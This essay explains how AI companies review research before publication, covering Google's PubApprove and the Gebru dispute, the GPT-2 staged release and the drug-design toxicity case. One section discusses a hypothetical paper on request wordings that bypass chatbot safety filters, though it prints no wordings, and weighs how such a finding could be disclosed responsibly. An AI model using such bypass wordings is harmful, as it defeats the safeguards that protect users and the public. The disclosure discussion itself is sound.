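# Internal publication review at AI companies

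## How machine learning research reaches the public and who can stop it

Internal publication review is the process by which a company decides whether, when and in what form its staff may make their research public. At AI companies it covers papers, blog posts and technical reports (a technical report is a company's own document about a model or method, which comes out without outside peer review). The people who carry out the review can approve a draft, ask for changes, delay it or block it. Google calls its process PubApprove. Practice varies a lot between companies. Microsoft Research had no similar process in 2020, according to the machine learning researcher John Langford in *What is the Right Response to Employer Misbehavior in Research?*

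For years companies made little use of their power to stop publication. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* recounts that big technology firms spent about a decade luring academics with high pay and a promise that they could go on publishing. After OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a commercial race, top firms began asking employees to keep their results secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers.

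Whether a company's refusal to publish keeps a result from the public depends on who else has a say. This is easiest to see by following one result all the way to the public.

### From experiment to conference

Imagine that a team at a large AI company is looking for a way to train language models with half the usual computing power.

Research can first be stopped before it produces any results. A university group often needs a grant, and a funding agency can turn down the proposal or attach conditions to the money. A company team uses its employer's money and machines, so only management can stop the work at this stage, by denying the team computing time. Refusing this early is the most thorough way to stop research because it leaves no draft to publish or leak, though a rival may still run the same experiment.

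Once a team has written up a method that works, the authors can stop the paper themselves if they decide the result is too dangerous to share. But researchers who delay or give up a publication lose reputation and follow-up work, as *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) points out. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine learning researchers on whether firms, governments and universities should all practise proper discussion of the ethics of publishing. It defined this as a discussion of at least an hour that includes the lead and senior authors and can end in a real decision, such as leaving out part of the research. In a company, authors who want to publish also need someone else's approval.

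The draft goes to colleagues, managers and sometimes lawyers for internal approval. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, often have to convince several staff members of the merits of publication, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). If the reviewers refuse, outsiders never see the text, but the company can still build the result into its next model. Blocking a paper at this stage therefore protects the public only from what other people would do with it. Secret research can speed up the development of harmful models just as open research can, according to Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in 许's Chinese news article on AI start-ups, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026).

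If the reviewers approve, the team posts a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review. Preprints usually go on arXiv, a free online repository. Volunteer moderators check each submission before it appears and can reject a paper that lacks originality or substance, contains plagiarism or false data, or breaks the format rules. They do not peer-review it, and none of arXiv's listed grounds for rejection concerns the harm a sound result could do. The list is not exhaustive, so a moderator might conceivably refuse a paper that explained how to build a weapon, but the company could immediately publish the same paper on its own website.

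arXiv has become stricter in 2026, and it is worth looking at what the new rules actually catch. On October 1 it limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the repository's own announcement, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle authors who use advanced AI tools. Submissions had reached 40,363 in September 2026, against 20,569 two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets in that one month. This is a limit on volume. A team with one dangerous paper is well under it. Even as a limit on volume it has a hole, since it applies to the person who submits and not to every author. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns, and a team of ten could in principle post twenty papers a month that way.

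arXiv's other recent rules are also about care and quality. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model now risk a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reports, and the typical evidence is a reference to a paper that does not exist. A carefully checked paper full of hazardous detail would pass. For review articles and position papers in computer science, arXiv relies on peer review elsewhere as its filter, but ordinary research papers are exempt, according to The Decoder. The half-price training method is an ordinary research paper.

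The team could also skip arXiv and write a blog post, as many AI firms now prefer to do, because a post needs nobody's consent outside the company. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, says in the article by 许 that peer review can take months or years, while start-ups move much faster and so announce their work in posts and technical reports. The company also decides when to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. Google waited three weeks to publish a six-page card, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), although it had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks.

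The last stage is the conference. Machine learning researchers submit much of their best work to large annual meetings such as NeurIPS, where volunteer reviewers accept or reject it. By then the preprint may have been online for months, and it stays online even if the reviewers reject the paper. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) argued that a rejected paper will probably get little attention, while acceptance gives risky work a seal of approval that makes readers trust it too easily. That seems right for unknown authors, but much less so for a leading AI company, whose name draws readers even without a conference's approval. The Institute also raised the possibility that risky research might be more dangerous if it goes "underground" than if respected venues publish it, in which case a rejection could do harm.

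In December 2020, some reviewers tried to put pressure on Google by refusing to review its papers, in protest at its treatment of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, VentureBeat reported. Google was then the world's largest contributor to AI conferences, so the threat mattered. But such a boycott only deprives a company of conference publications and doesn't stop it from posting its papers online.

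Biotechnology and computer security, which also produce dangerous results, have established procedures and institutions for deciding when to restrict a release. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) notes this in arguing that AI researchers should think harder about their own norms. Neither arXiv nor ordinary conference review makes such decisions for machine learning.

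### What gives the company its power

A company's control over a paper starts with the employment contract. Such contracts typically make the employer the owner of what an employee produces at work and forbid the employee to disclose confidential information, usually even after leaving. A researcher who posts a paper without permission risks dismissal and a lawsuit. arXiv treats announced papers as permanent, but it will consider removing one if the submitter had no legal right to license it, which could be the case when the submitter's employer owns the text.

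A researcher who resigns can take ideas but must leave behind the code, data and machines, without which it is hard to repeat a large experiment or prove that it worked. Academia and industry had fairly equal shares of AI research until the early 2000s. Since then, industry has gained an advantage in computing power and data, which also makes it easier to hire talent, as Eastwood reports for the MIT Sloan School of Management from a study in the journal *Science*.

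Contracts can also bind people the company does not employ. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models publish, according to a Reuters report summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

A company's power to block papers is limited because good researchers can leave. Langford argued in *What is the Right Response to Employer Misbehavior in Research?* that companies compete hard for top researchers, and that doubts about being able to publish push many of them towards other offers. A company that blocks too many papers would therefore find it harder to recruit. This check depends on some rival offering more freedom. If the top firms all tighten their rules at about the same time, as the account in Semafor suggests they did, a researcher who wants both frontier-scale computing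 and the right to publish has few places to go. Langford warned in 2020 of a possible future in which a few large companies do all industrial research in secret, their staff cannot easily change jobs, and outsiders lack the context to contribute.

### How much research passes through a company

Who produces the most machine learning research depends heavily on whether one counts models or papers. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics on the field. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42 of the 95, and academia produced one. The list is not a census, because the research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, for reasons such as state-of-the-art performance or high citation rates.

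Industry wrote only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 68.1% from academia, 12.4% from government institutions and 4.6% from nonprofits. These figures exclude papers whose authors' affiliations are unknown. In the United States, industry's share was higher, at about a quarter. By this measure, most AI research does not go through a company's internal review.

Counting papers treats a minor variation on an old method the same as a breakthrough. Stanford HAI also tracks the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, and industry's number fell from 17 in 2021 to 6 in 2024. This may be partly because companies are keeping their best work to themselves. But the count seems to leave out papers that companies wrote jointly with universities, since Google alone had its name on seven of the top 100 in 2024. Recent papers are also still gathering citations, so the list can change.

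The lack of papers is more striking among younger companies. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, led a team that looked at all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. As 许 reports, more than half had never supplied the first or corresponding author of a paper or preprint. Together, the unicorns accounted for about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025. Even at OpenAI, which has some 4,500 employees, only eight people had five or more papers that met the team's criteria. The study did not track blog posts and technical reports, where many of these firms put their work, and it left out Google and Microsoft because it covered only private companies. It also cannot show why a company published nothing. Reviewers may have blocked its papers, or nobody there may have wanted to write one.

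Much capable research therefore happens where no company can block its publication. University groups, government institutes, nonprofits and independent researchers can post what they like, subject to their own institutions' rules and their funders' conditions. Some work on large models. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, develops the OLMo models. Its OLMo 3.1 Think 32B roughly matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), largely through careful selection of training data. If a paper has both company and university authors, the company can order its own staff to take their names off, but it has no such authority over the university co-authors.

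### The claim that the company is the last gatekeeper

If funders, moderators and conference reviewers can do so little, a company's own review may be the only point at which anyone can still keep its researchers' results private. This gatekeeper claim has two parts, and one can be true without the other. The first is that nobody outside the company can stop the paper, which the path above largely supports. The second is that the company can keep the knowledge from spreading, which depends on how hard the result is for others to rediscover.

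An idea that a university group could test on a few machines will probably surface elsewhere before long, so a company that refuses to publish it only delays it. A refusal is more likely to stop a finding that requires access to an unreleased frontier model, because few others could make it. Companies also increasingly withhold what outsiders would need in order to try, and 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code.

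Even effective publication review may not be meant to benefit the public, since a company could have any of three purposes in reviewing its researchers' papers. It may want to protect the public from an information hazard, which is true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it. It may want to protect trade secrets and its lead over competitors. The Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported in 2025 that the lab had introduced stricter vetting, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI (cited in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Or it may want to protect its reputation and its legal position. According to researchers cited in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind held back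 work that showed Google's own models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

These purposes can all apply to one paper. A company might hold back the half-price training method because cheap training would help a malicious group, because rivals would copy it within weeks, or because the paper would reveal that the team had trained on copyrighted books. In each case, people outside the company would see only that no paper came out.

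## The steps of an internal review, from draft to approval

Google's review is the best documented of any AI company's, mostly because one dispute made parts of it public. In late 2020, Google ordered Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of its Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its Google authors' names. Internal emails leaked, researchers talked to reporters, and the company explained itself publicly. Most of what outsiders know therefore concerns papers about AI ethics. These seem to have met more resistance than ordinary technical papers, so the process may look stricter from outside than most authors found it.

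Google (2008) told prospective recruits on its research blog that it was easy to publish papers, give talks and release code at the company.

### A paper's route through PubApprove

Authors often share a draft before the formal review begins. Gebru sent hers to more than 30 researchers for comments, and had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she wrote it. She described this in an email to colleagues, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed in full along with one from Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's research division. Dean's email is the closest thing to an official account of the review procedure.

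The authors then file the paper for review. Dean wrote that every paper Google staff want to submit to an outside venue has to go through the review, and the company requires two weeks for it. Suppose the team with the half-price training method wants to submit to a conference with a May 15 deadline. It has to file by May 1, which is a sacrifice because people in this field run experiments and rewrite until the last night.

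Next, reviewers read the draft. Dean called them a cross-functional team, meaning people from different departments, but did not say which ones. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) cites eight current and former employees who said that the standard review looks for pitfalls such as disclosing trade secrets. For the half-price method, a reviewer might ask whether the experiments section reveals what data Google is using for its next model.

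Some papers go through additional review. In 2020 Google began sending papers on a list of sensitive topics to legal, policy and public relations staff, though lawyers had already been reading some papers for years. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning waited for months in 2016 while managers debated whether Google should publicly discuss discriminatory software at all. Margaret Mitchell, who later led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, chose smile detection for her first Google paper partly because people like smiles, but she still had to attend rounds of meetings with lawyers about how to handle race and gender. Reuters found that authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails over another paper, on language models that leak personal data.

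At the end, the reviewers approve the paper, ask for changes or refuse it. Dean wrote that changes are common and that reviewers sometimes judge a paper unsuitable for submission. Other Google researchers told Simonite that authors can usually work through managers' objections.

Approval isn't necessarily final. Gebru filed her paper on October 7, 2020 and got approval a day later, according to Vice's *Google’s Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits*. The authors submitted it to a conference. The cross-functional team then reviewed it, and Dean and another research executive, Megan Kacholia, decided that it did not meet Google's bar for publication. Dean complained that the authors had given only a day's notice and that the paper had gone out before the reviewers responded. If that is right, a quick sign-off was enough to let the authors submit, but a slower review could overrule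 it weeks later. John Langford, in *What is the Right Response to Employer Misbehavior in Research?*, thought such a reversal was probably highly unusual.

It also follows that nobody enforced the two-week rule at the point of sign-off. Employees who defended Gebru said that last-minute approvals were normal.

In February 2021, Google's research executives told staff that they would change the review procedures before July, and that teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and help scientists navigate the reviews. Most papers would need no extra vetting, according to the Reuters story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Pledges Changes To Research Oversight After Internal Revolt*. But a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other in-house experts.

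It is hard to tell how much changed in practice. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) reported that the company had updated its research review to make it more consistent and transparent, but did not describe the changes. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the Ethical AI team who left in February 2022, called the approval process arduous and arbitrary, and said that a paper's reception varied enormously depending on the reviewer. Hanna had gone to work at Gebru's new institute and was not a neutral witness. However, Google declined to answer when Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) asked whether the process had changed yet, and a company that had made its reviews more consistent would normally be happy to explain how.

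### The separate route for code and data

Machine learning papers often come with code, a trained model or a dataset. Google handles these through a different procedure from the papers themselves, for which it has published its staff instructions in *Getting Approval*. The instructions include arrangements for interns in 2020, so they date from about the time of the Gebru dispute.

At Google, the author opens an entry in an internal launch-tracking system, links to the code and presses a button next to each approver's name to request a review. Reviewers check that the code does not expose the company's "secret sauce", such as its methods for ranking search results, and that releasing it would help users and not just competitors. They also look at patents, privacy, the licences of any borrowed code and whether the release would break a country's laws. If the code collects data about users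 and sends it to Google, the lawyers must also review it.

The author's manager makes the main decision, because the office that handles open-source releases often lacks the context to judge. An unsure manager can refer it to a director or vice president. Google tells managers to generally approve releases unless they have a good reason not to, such as a proprietary algorithm that the company wants to keep for business reasons, an undesirable clash with another Google project, or missing tests or documentation.

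An author who reads these instructions knows who will decide, on what grounds, and what the default decision is. Dean's description of the paper review includes much less of this information. The two routes can also lead to different decisions about the same work. Google might let the half-price team publish a paper that describes its method in general terms, but refuse to release the training code as a proprietary algorithm. Readers would then know the method exists but might struggle to reproduce it.

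### The AI Principles review

In 2018, after staff protests over a military contract, Google adopted ethical principles for AI and set up a review to apply them. This review is separate from PubApprove and covers products and business deals as well as research. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary, divides the review into four stages.

The first step is intake. Any team at Google can ask for advice, but the reviewers also look at a continuing stream of new research papers, product ideas and other projects, so they may review a paper without being asked. Releasing machine learning code, models or datasets also leads to a review, because Google checks all such releases against its AI Principles.

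In the analysis stage, reviewers identify the principles that apply and weigh the possible benefits and harms. They consult specialists on privacy, security or fairness where necessary, and they follow precedent. In 2019, for example, a review committee in Google's cloud business decided against a product for judging people's creditworthiness because it might disadvantage women and racial minorities. The committee confirmed the decision in 2020. A second committee then turned down many proposals for custom credit systems, and the cloud business eventually paused all such work, Google reported. Precedent makes decisions more predictable for people who know the earlier cases, but an author who can't see the case file may find it harder to argue with than a reviewer's opinion.

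In 2022 the central review team adopted a more formal way of measuring risk, which Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) sets out. Reviewers multiply the magnitude of a harm by its likelihood and frequency:

risk = magnitude × likelihood × frequency

By this formula, a harm that is ten times as severe but a hundred times less likely counts for a tenth as much. Reviewers estimate the inherent risk (the risk before any safeguards) and match it to possible remedies. They also count the harm of not launching, such as patients going without a helpful diagnostic tool. The formula seems better suited to products than to papers, because a product team can limit who uses its system and watch what happens. Reviewers of a paper have to predict what strangers will do with it over many years, so two of the three numbers are close to guesswork.

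The third stage is the decision to pursue the project or drop it. Cases that might affect several products go to a council of senior executives, the Advanced Technology Review Council. In 2021 this council considered large language models as a whole. It ruled that research on them could continue cautiously but that Google should not launch one without a full AI Principles review. The history of LaMDA, a conversational model, fits this distinction between research and launch. Google published a research paper on it in 2022, while the model went through eleven separate reviews and outsiders tried applications based on it in an online test space.

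In the last stage, adjustment, reviewers can recommend tests or safeguards, and they sometimes consult outside advisers such as human rights experts. For example, researchers who had built a dataset for measuring gender errors in machine translation applied for a review themselves and asked for fairness testing. The reviewers examined why the team had used Wikipedia biographies, how it balanced men and women, and how it dealt with the shortage of articles about non-binary people. They recommended publishing a data card, a structured document on how the dataset was made and tested, and the researchers released the dataset to the public. By contrast, Google kept Imagen, a text-to-image model, from public use because its own tests had found that the model favoured lighter skin and reproduced gender stereotypes about jobs.

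Google completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months, some of which led it to modify research on visual speech recognition, according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*. By 2022 the central team was doing hundreds of reviews a year across research and products. Reviewers could approve a project outright, approve it with recommendations or call for a more thorough rework.

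Almost all of this description comes from Google, which naturally picked cases that reflect well on it. There is also no sign that this process decided the best-known case, that of Gebru's paper. Gebru had mentioned the paper to Marian Croak, a member of the executive council, who thought it sounded interesting and asked for a copy. By Simonite's account, the order to withdraw the paper arrived before Gebru could send it.

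The structure has since changed. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves the release of models, and expert risk reviews for the many applications built on them. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members advises on long-term risks. These bodies deal with models, products and strategy. The fullest account of how DeepMind reviews papers is still the one its scientists gave the Financial Times.

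### Microsoft's lighter arrangement

Gebru's own time at Microsoft Research gives some support to Langford's remark that it had no similar review in 2020. In early 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, published evidence that commercial systems for detecting gender in photos worked almost perfectly on white men and badly on Black women. Microsoft's system was among those they tested, and Gebru had given her bosses little warning. Simonite reports that a product manager questioned her about the study and the matter went no further. The lab put a New York Times article about the findings on its homepage.

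Microsoft kept its research division fairly isolated from the business to give researchers freedom. The company reviewed its cloud computing deals for ethical problems but apparently saw less need to review papers. A company that works this way relies on its authors to spot trade secrets and legal problems, and it has to accept occasional embarrassment. Both accounts predate the commercial race that ChatGPT started, so Microsoft may have become stricter since.

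### Checking whether a paper is right

A company might also want to know whether its paper is correct, apart from any concerns about trade secrets or ethics. Its own experts can in some ways check this better than a conference reviewer can, because they can look at the code and data and perhaps rerun an experiment.

Dean gave scholarly reasons for refusing Gebru's paper. He wrote that it discussed the environmental cost of large models but ignored later work on making them more efficient, and that it raised the problem of bias but ignored recent research on reducing it. Google's reviewers could probably refuse a paper for its quality, but they seem not to have checked the quality of every paper. Employees who spoke to Reuters described a search for pitfalls like leaked secrets, and Gebru's first approval took a single day, which is too short to check a long survey of the literature properly.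 Missing citations also usually lead to a revision, as many AI researchers pointed out at the time, and the conference's own reviewers accepted the paper.

Software can now do part of the reading. In 2026 the NeurIPS conference offered authors feedback from a Google tool that uses language models to look for problems in their papers. NeurIPS (2026) warned that the tool may miss real flaws or flag correct statements as errors, and it left authors responsible for verifying the feedback. A company could run a similar tool on every draft at little cost, but someone who understands the paper would still have to check which of the flagged errors are real.

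Language models also write papers, much faster than anyone can check them. Suppose a company has 700 mathematics manuscripts by one of its models ready to post, and 300 come with proof code that a computer can check.

A proof checker such as Lean can check that code mechanically and reject the proof if any step doesn't follow, so it would catch a sign error in the middle of an argument. The human reviewer only has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. The other 400 manuscripts have no such code. Checking them at one per day, which is optimistic for research mathematics, would take a mathematician more than a year and a half of working days. A company producing papers at this rate can hold them back until it has formal proofs, or post them and let readers find the mistakes.

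That may be a reasonable trade-off for sign errors in pure mathematics, since anyone can withdraw a wrong proof and little harm results. It would be a bad one for a paper with dangerous details, which readers could copy before the company took it down. A proof checker also doesn't help with most machine learning papers, because their claims depend on experiments. To check that a training method halves computing costs, for example, someone has to run the experiments again.

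### Four choices that shape a review

The outcome of a review depends heavily on who can reject a paper and how many people must approve it. For code releases, Google gives the main decision to the author's manager, who knows the work and often benefits when the team publishes. In Gebru's case, two executives made the decision after a group that included product leaders had found the paper unacceptable. Product leaders gain little from a paper that criticises what they sell. One committee in Google's cloud business has four senior executives, who must all agree before a customer project can go ahead. If each of them would independently object to one case in ten, the committee would clear only about 66% of cases (0.9 to the fourth power). If three votes out of four were enough, it would clear about 95%. Real committee members influence each other, so the gap would probably be smaller, but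 adding lawyers, publicists and product managers to a paper's list of approvers also lowers its chance of approval, even if each of them is quite lenient.

Companies also decide whether to give authors the reasons in writing. In the code procedure, reviewers post their comments and questions in the launch entry. Gebru's manager received a document listing her paper's supposed flaws, with instructions to read it to her but not send it, and she never learned who had written it. Google later explained that managers feared she would spread the feedback around the company. Companies may also avoid putting objections in writing because written objections can surface in a lawsuit. But authors can hardly correct a paper from criticism they have heard only once. After the dispute, some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that industry researchers also tell readers who had vetted their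 work and how.

Google's two-week rule set a deadline for authors to file, but it is less clear that it obliged reviewers to answer within the two weeks. Gebru wrote that she had heard nothing from the public relations and policy staff in two months except requests for updates. When a conference has a fixed submission deadline, a reviewer can block a paper by not responding. A rule that a paper counts as approved after two weeks without an objection would shift the pressure to reviewers, but it would also let through some papers that no reviewer had read.

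Finally, authors may or may not be able to appeal a decision against them. Cases in the AI Principles review can be escalated, but Google presents this as a way to settle hard cases and does not mention a right for authors to use it. This is a little odd, because the fourth principle calls for AI systems that give people relevant explanations and a chance to appeal. Gebru tried to make her case anyway, in a six-page response that she spent Thanksgiving writing. It asked how she might revise the paper, and she sent it to Kacholia, one of the two executives who had made the decision.

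## Review for dangerous information

Reviewers who check a paper for dangerous information have to estimate what it would enable readers to do that they could not do before. How alarming the subject sounds is a poor guide to this, because a paper about a deadly toxin may only repeat what is in any university library, and a dry paper about software may give an attacker a missing step.

In a hypothetical case, researchers at an AI company find a way to word requests that gets past the safety filters of most chatbots, including those of rival companies, and want to post a paper about it.

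### What a hazard reviewer asks

The reviewer might begin by asking who could misuse the result. The most worrying papers describe something that many people could use but few could have discovered. Anyone with a chatbot account could copy a jailbreak prompt. Other results are useful only to people with a well-equipped laboratory or a large computing cluster, mostly governments and big companies, which may well be able to find the result on their own.

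The risk of publishing a paper also depends on how much it adds to what is already public. Suppose 100 people want to use chatbots for serious crime. 60 of them already know a trick like the one in the paper from online forums, and 90 would know one if the paper came out. Publication would then equip 30 more people. If another team is going to post the same trick in three months anyway, publication equips those 30 people three months early. Reviewers won't have numbers this exact, but they can search the forums and ask colleagues who else is working on the problem.

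Companies that run chatbots on their own servers would also read the paper. They could change their filters within days and would probably gain more from it than attackers would. But a developer can't update copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so attackers who use those copies would keep their advantage.

The reviewer also has to work out which details are dangerous. The filter paper might explain why the filters fail, report how often they fail, and list wordings that get past them. Other developers need the explanation and the failure rate to see that they have a problem, while an attacker mostly wants the list. In many papers, the details that help developers are harder to separate from those that help attackers, and sometimes the most useful thing an attacker can learn is that the attack is possible.

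### The available answers

If the company published everything, developers and attackers would learn of the weakness on the same day, and other researchers could check the result. It could instead publish the paper without the list of wordings, which would make the attack harder to copy but also the claim harder to check. It could also delay the paper, but that would only help if someone used the time to fix the problem.

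That is a reason to warn the affected companies first and publish once they have repaired their filters. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) summarises the long argument that led computer security researchers to this compromise. Some held that publicising a flaw shows attackers how to exploit it, while others held that people can only protect themselves against flaws they know about and that publicity pushes vendors to fix them. Researchers now usually keep a flaw under embargo while the vendor fixes it. Some groups, including Google's Project Zero, set a strict deadline, because otherwise a vendor that didn't want to pay for a fix could keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

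The company could also post the paper but give the list only to researchers who apply and pass a check. It could publish nothing and share the work privately with a few developers and government agencies. Or it could tell nobody and still repair its own chatbot. That would protect its customers, and it would also give the company a selling point because its rivals' chatbots would stay vulnerable.

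Real decisions usually combine several of these.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was publishing a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was previously known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds.

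OpenAI had judged that the danger lay in the model, not the paper. This position was slightly awkward because the paper mainly showed that an existing design worked much better at more than ten times the size, and anyone with enough money could act on that finding. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

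In May the company adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing larger and larger versions with time in between to watch for harm.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available from OpenAI | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

(OpenAI at first gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions.)

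The May decision is one of the few for which a company has published its criteria. OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human work was still needed, and how soon others were likely to replicate the model. It also considered evidence of actual use, demand for harmless uses, and the opinions of outside experts, and said it was still uncertain about some of these factors. The list covers most of what the reviewer in the chatbot case would want to know, but the criteria are unweighted, so two reviewers could apply them to the same model and disagree.

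Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 privately with research partners. In August, OpenAI reported that a Cornell University team had found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for their own ideologies.

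Cornell also asked people to rate the credibility of text from each size of model on a ten-point scale. The 355 million version scored 6.07, the 774 million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said in November that the small last increase made it more inclined to release the full model. This reasoning is sensible for a single step, but the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355 million version, and most of that rise came with the August release. A company that compares each version only with the one before can approve a series of small steps that add up to a change it would have rejected at the start.

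Defences had not caught up by November. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but on a real website most of the posts it flagged could still be human-written. Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 100, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the human posts. It would flag 95 of GPT-2's posts and 495 human ones, so more than four out of five flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI agreed that the detector was not accurate enough to use by itself, and released the detector along with the model.

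Other groups had replicated GPT-2 months earlier. In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five of them. That same month, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues released a full-size copy, described in *OpenGPT-2*, that performed about as well as the original on most of their tests. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000, and Google provided the machines. Much of their code came from Grover, a similar model whose makers had also held back their largest version. The students had tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators with technical questions but couldn't reach them.

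Gokaslan and colleagues argued that withholding the model achieved little because so many people could replicate it. They also argued that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. The data they collected for the project attracted new interest four years later, during the chatbot boom, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

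OpenAI's approach influenced some people outside the company. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher announced that he had replicated the model and would release it in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. The Grover team and the developer Hugging Face adopted similar caution. But persuasion has to work on every group with a copy, because any one of them can make the model public.

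### Caution or publicity

Many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was a stunt. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, called it irresponsible fear-mongering for the sake of publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had given a few journalists the full model before publishing the research, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the academic reaction as largely negative, with many language researchers saying that the model was nothing special. CSET found that people who worked on AI policy were mostly positive, even though they did not consider this model especially risky.

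The best evidence for the critics who saw a publicity campaign is that OpenAI let journalists try GPT-2 early, while most researchers could not check the company's claims. A company worried only about misuse had no need to do that. But OpenAI also said from the first day that others could replicate the model and that it was not sure its decision was right, which would be odd in a pure publicity campaign. It could easily have wanted both to be cautious and to attract attention.

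The staged release seems to have provided little protection. By November 2019, three months after a full-size copy had appeared online, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It's more likely that the model wasn't very dangerous than that the smaller releases gave people time to prepare. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that a staged release was not particularly useful for work this easy to replicate, but might set a precedent for later projects.

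OpenAI's strongest defence of its GPT-2 release came from its policy director, Jack Clark, who told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. The Partnership on AI, a coalition to which OpenAI belongs, started a project on publication norms in 2019, partly to collect questions that scientists should ask before they publish. The Partnership's research director, Peter Eckersley, considered the GPT-2 release a useful experiment because the debate had shown how many subtle decisions are involved.

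### Toxic molecules from drug-design software

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to talk about how people might misuse such software. The company's scientists tried this with their own program. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 substances, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

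Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program. They decided not to narrow down the list by computer and not to make or test anything. In 2022 they and their co-authors published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The review article *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes it as a warning that left out operational detail. The team also briefed the White House science office.

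The head of the company co-wrote the commentary, so the authors had nobody above them to convince. The journal had outside experts review it, but by then the program had already produced its list. Stopping the work early protected the public better than any later editing could have, because a ranked list of the best candidates would have been a hazard on the company's computers even if it was never published.

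Ekins and Urbina did publish the basic idea, that software for finding medicines can also find poisons. That was probably not the dangerous part, because the idea had occurred to them soon after they received the invitation, and people with the skills to carry it out would presumably think of it too. Officials and drug companies were less likely to have considered it, and they gained the most from the warning.

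Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, was not persuaded that the danger was real. She told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theoretical possibilities into weapons, and that regulation might be premature without better evidence. Her objection is fair, but nobody could responsibly supply that evidence, because the scientists would have had to make the molecules to prove that they worked as weapons. Reviewers of this kind of research therefore often have to rely on predictions, and they can't find out afterwards whether they were too cautious.

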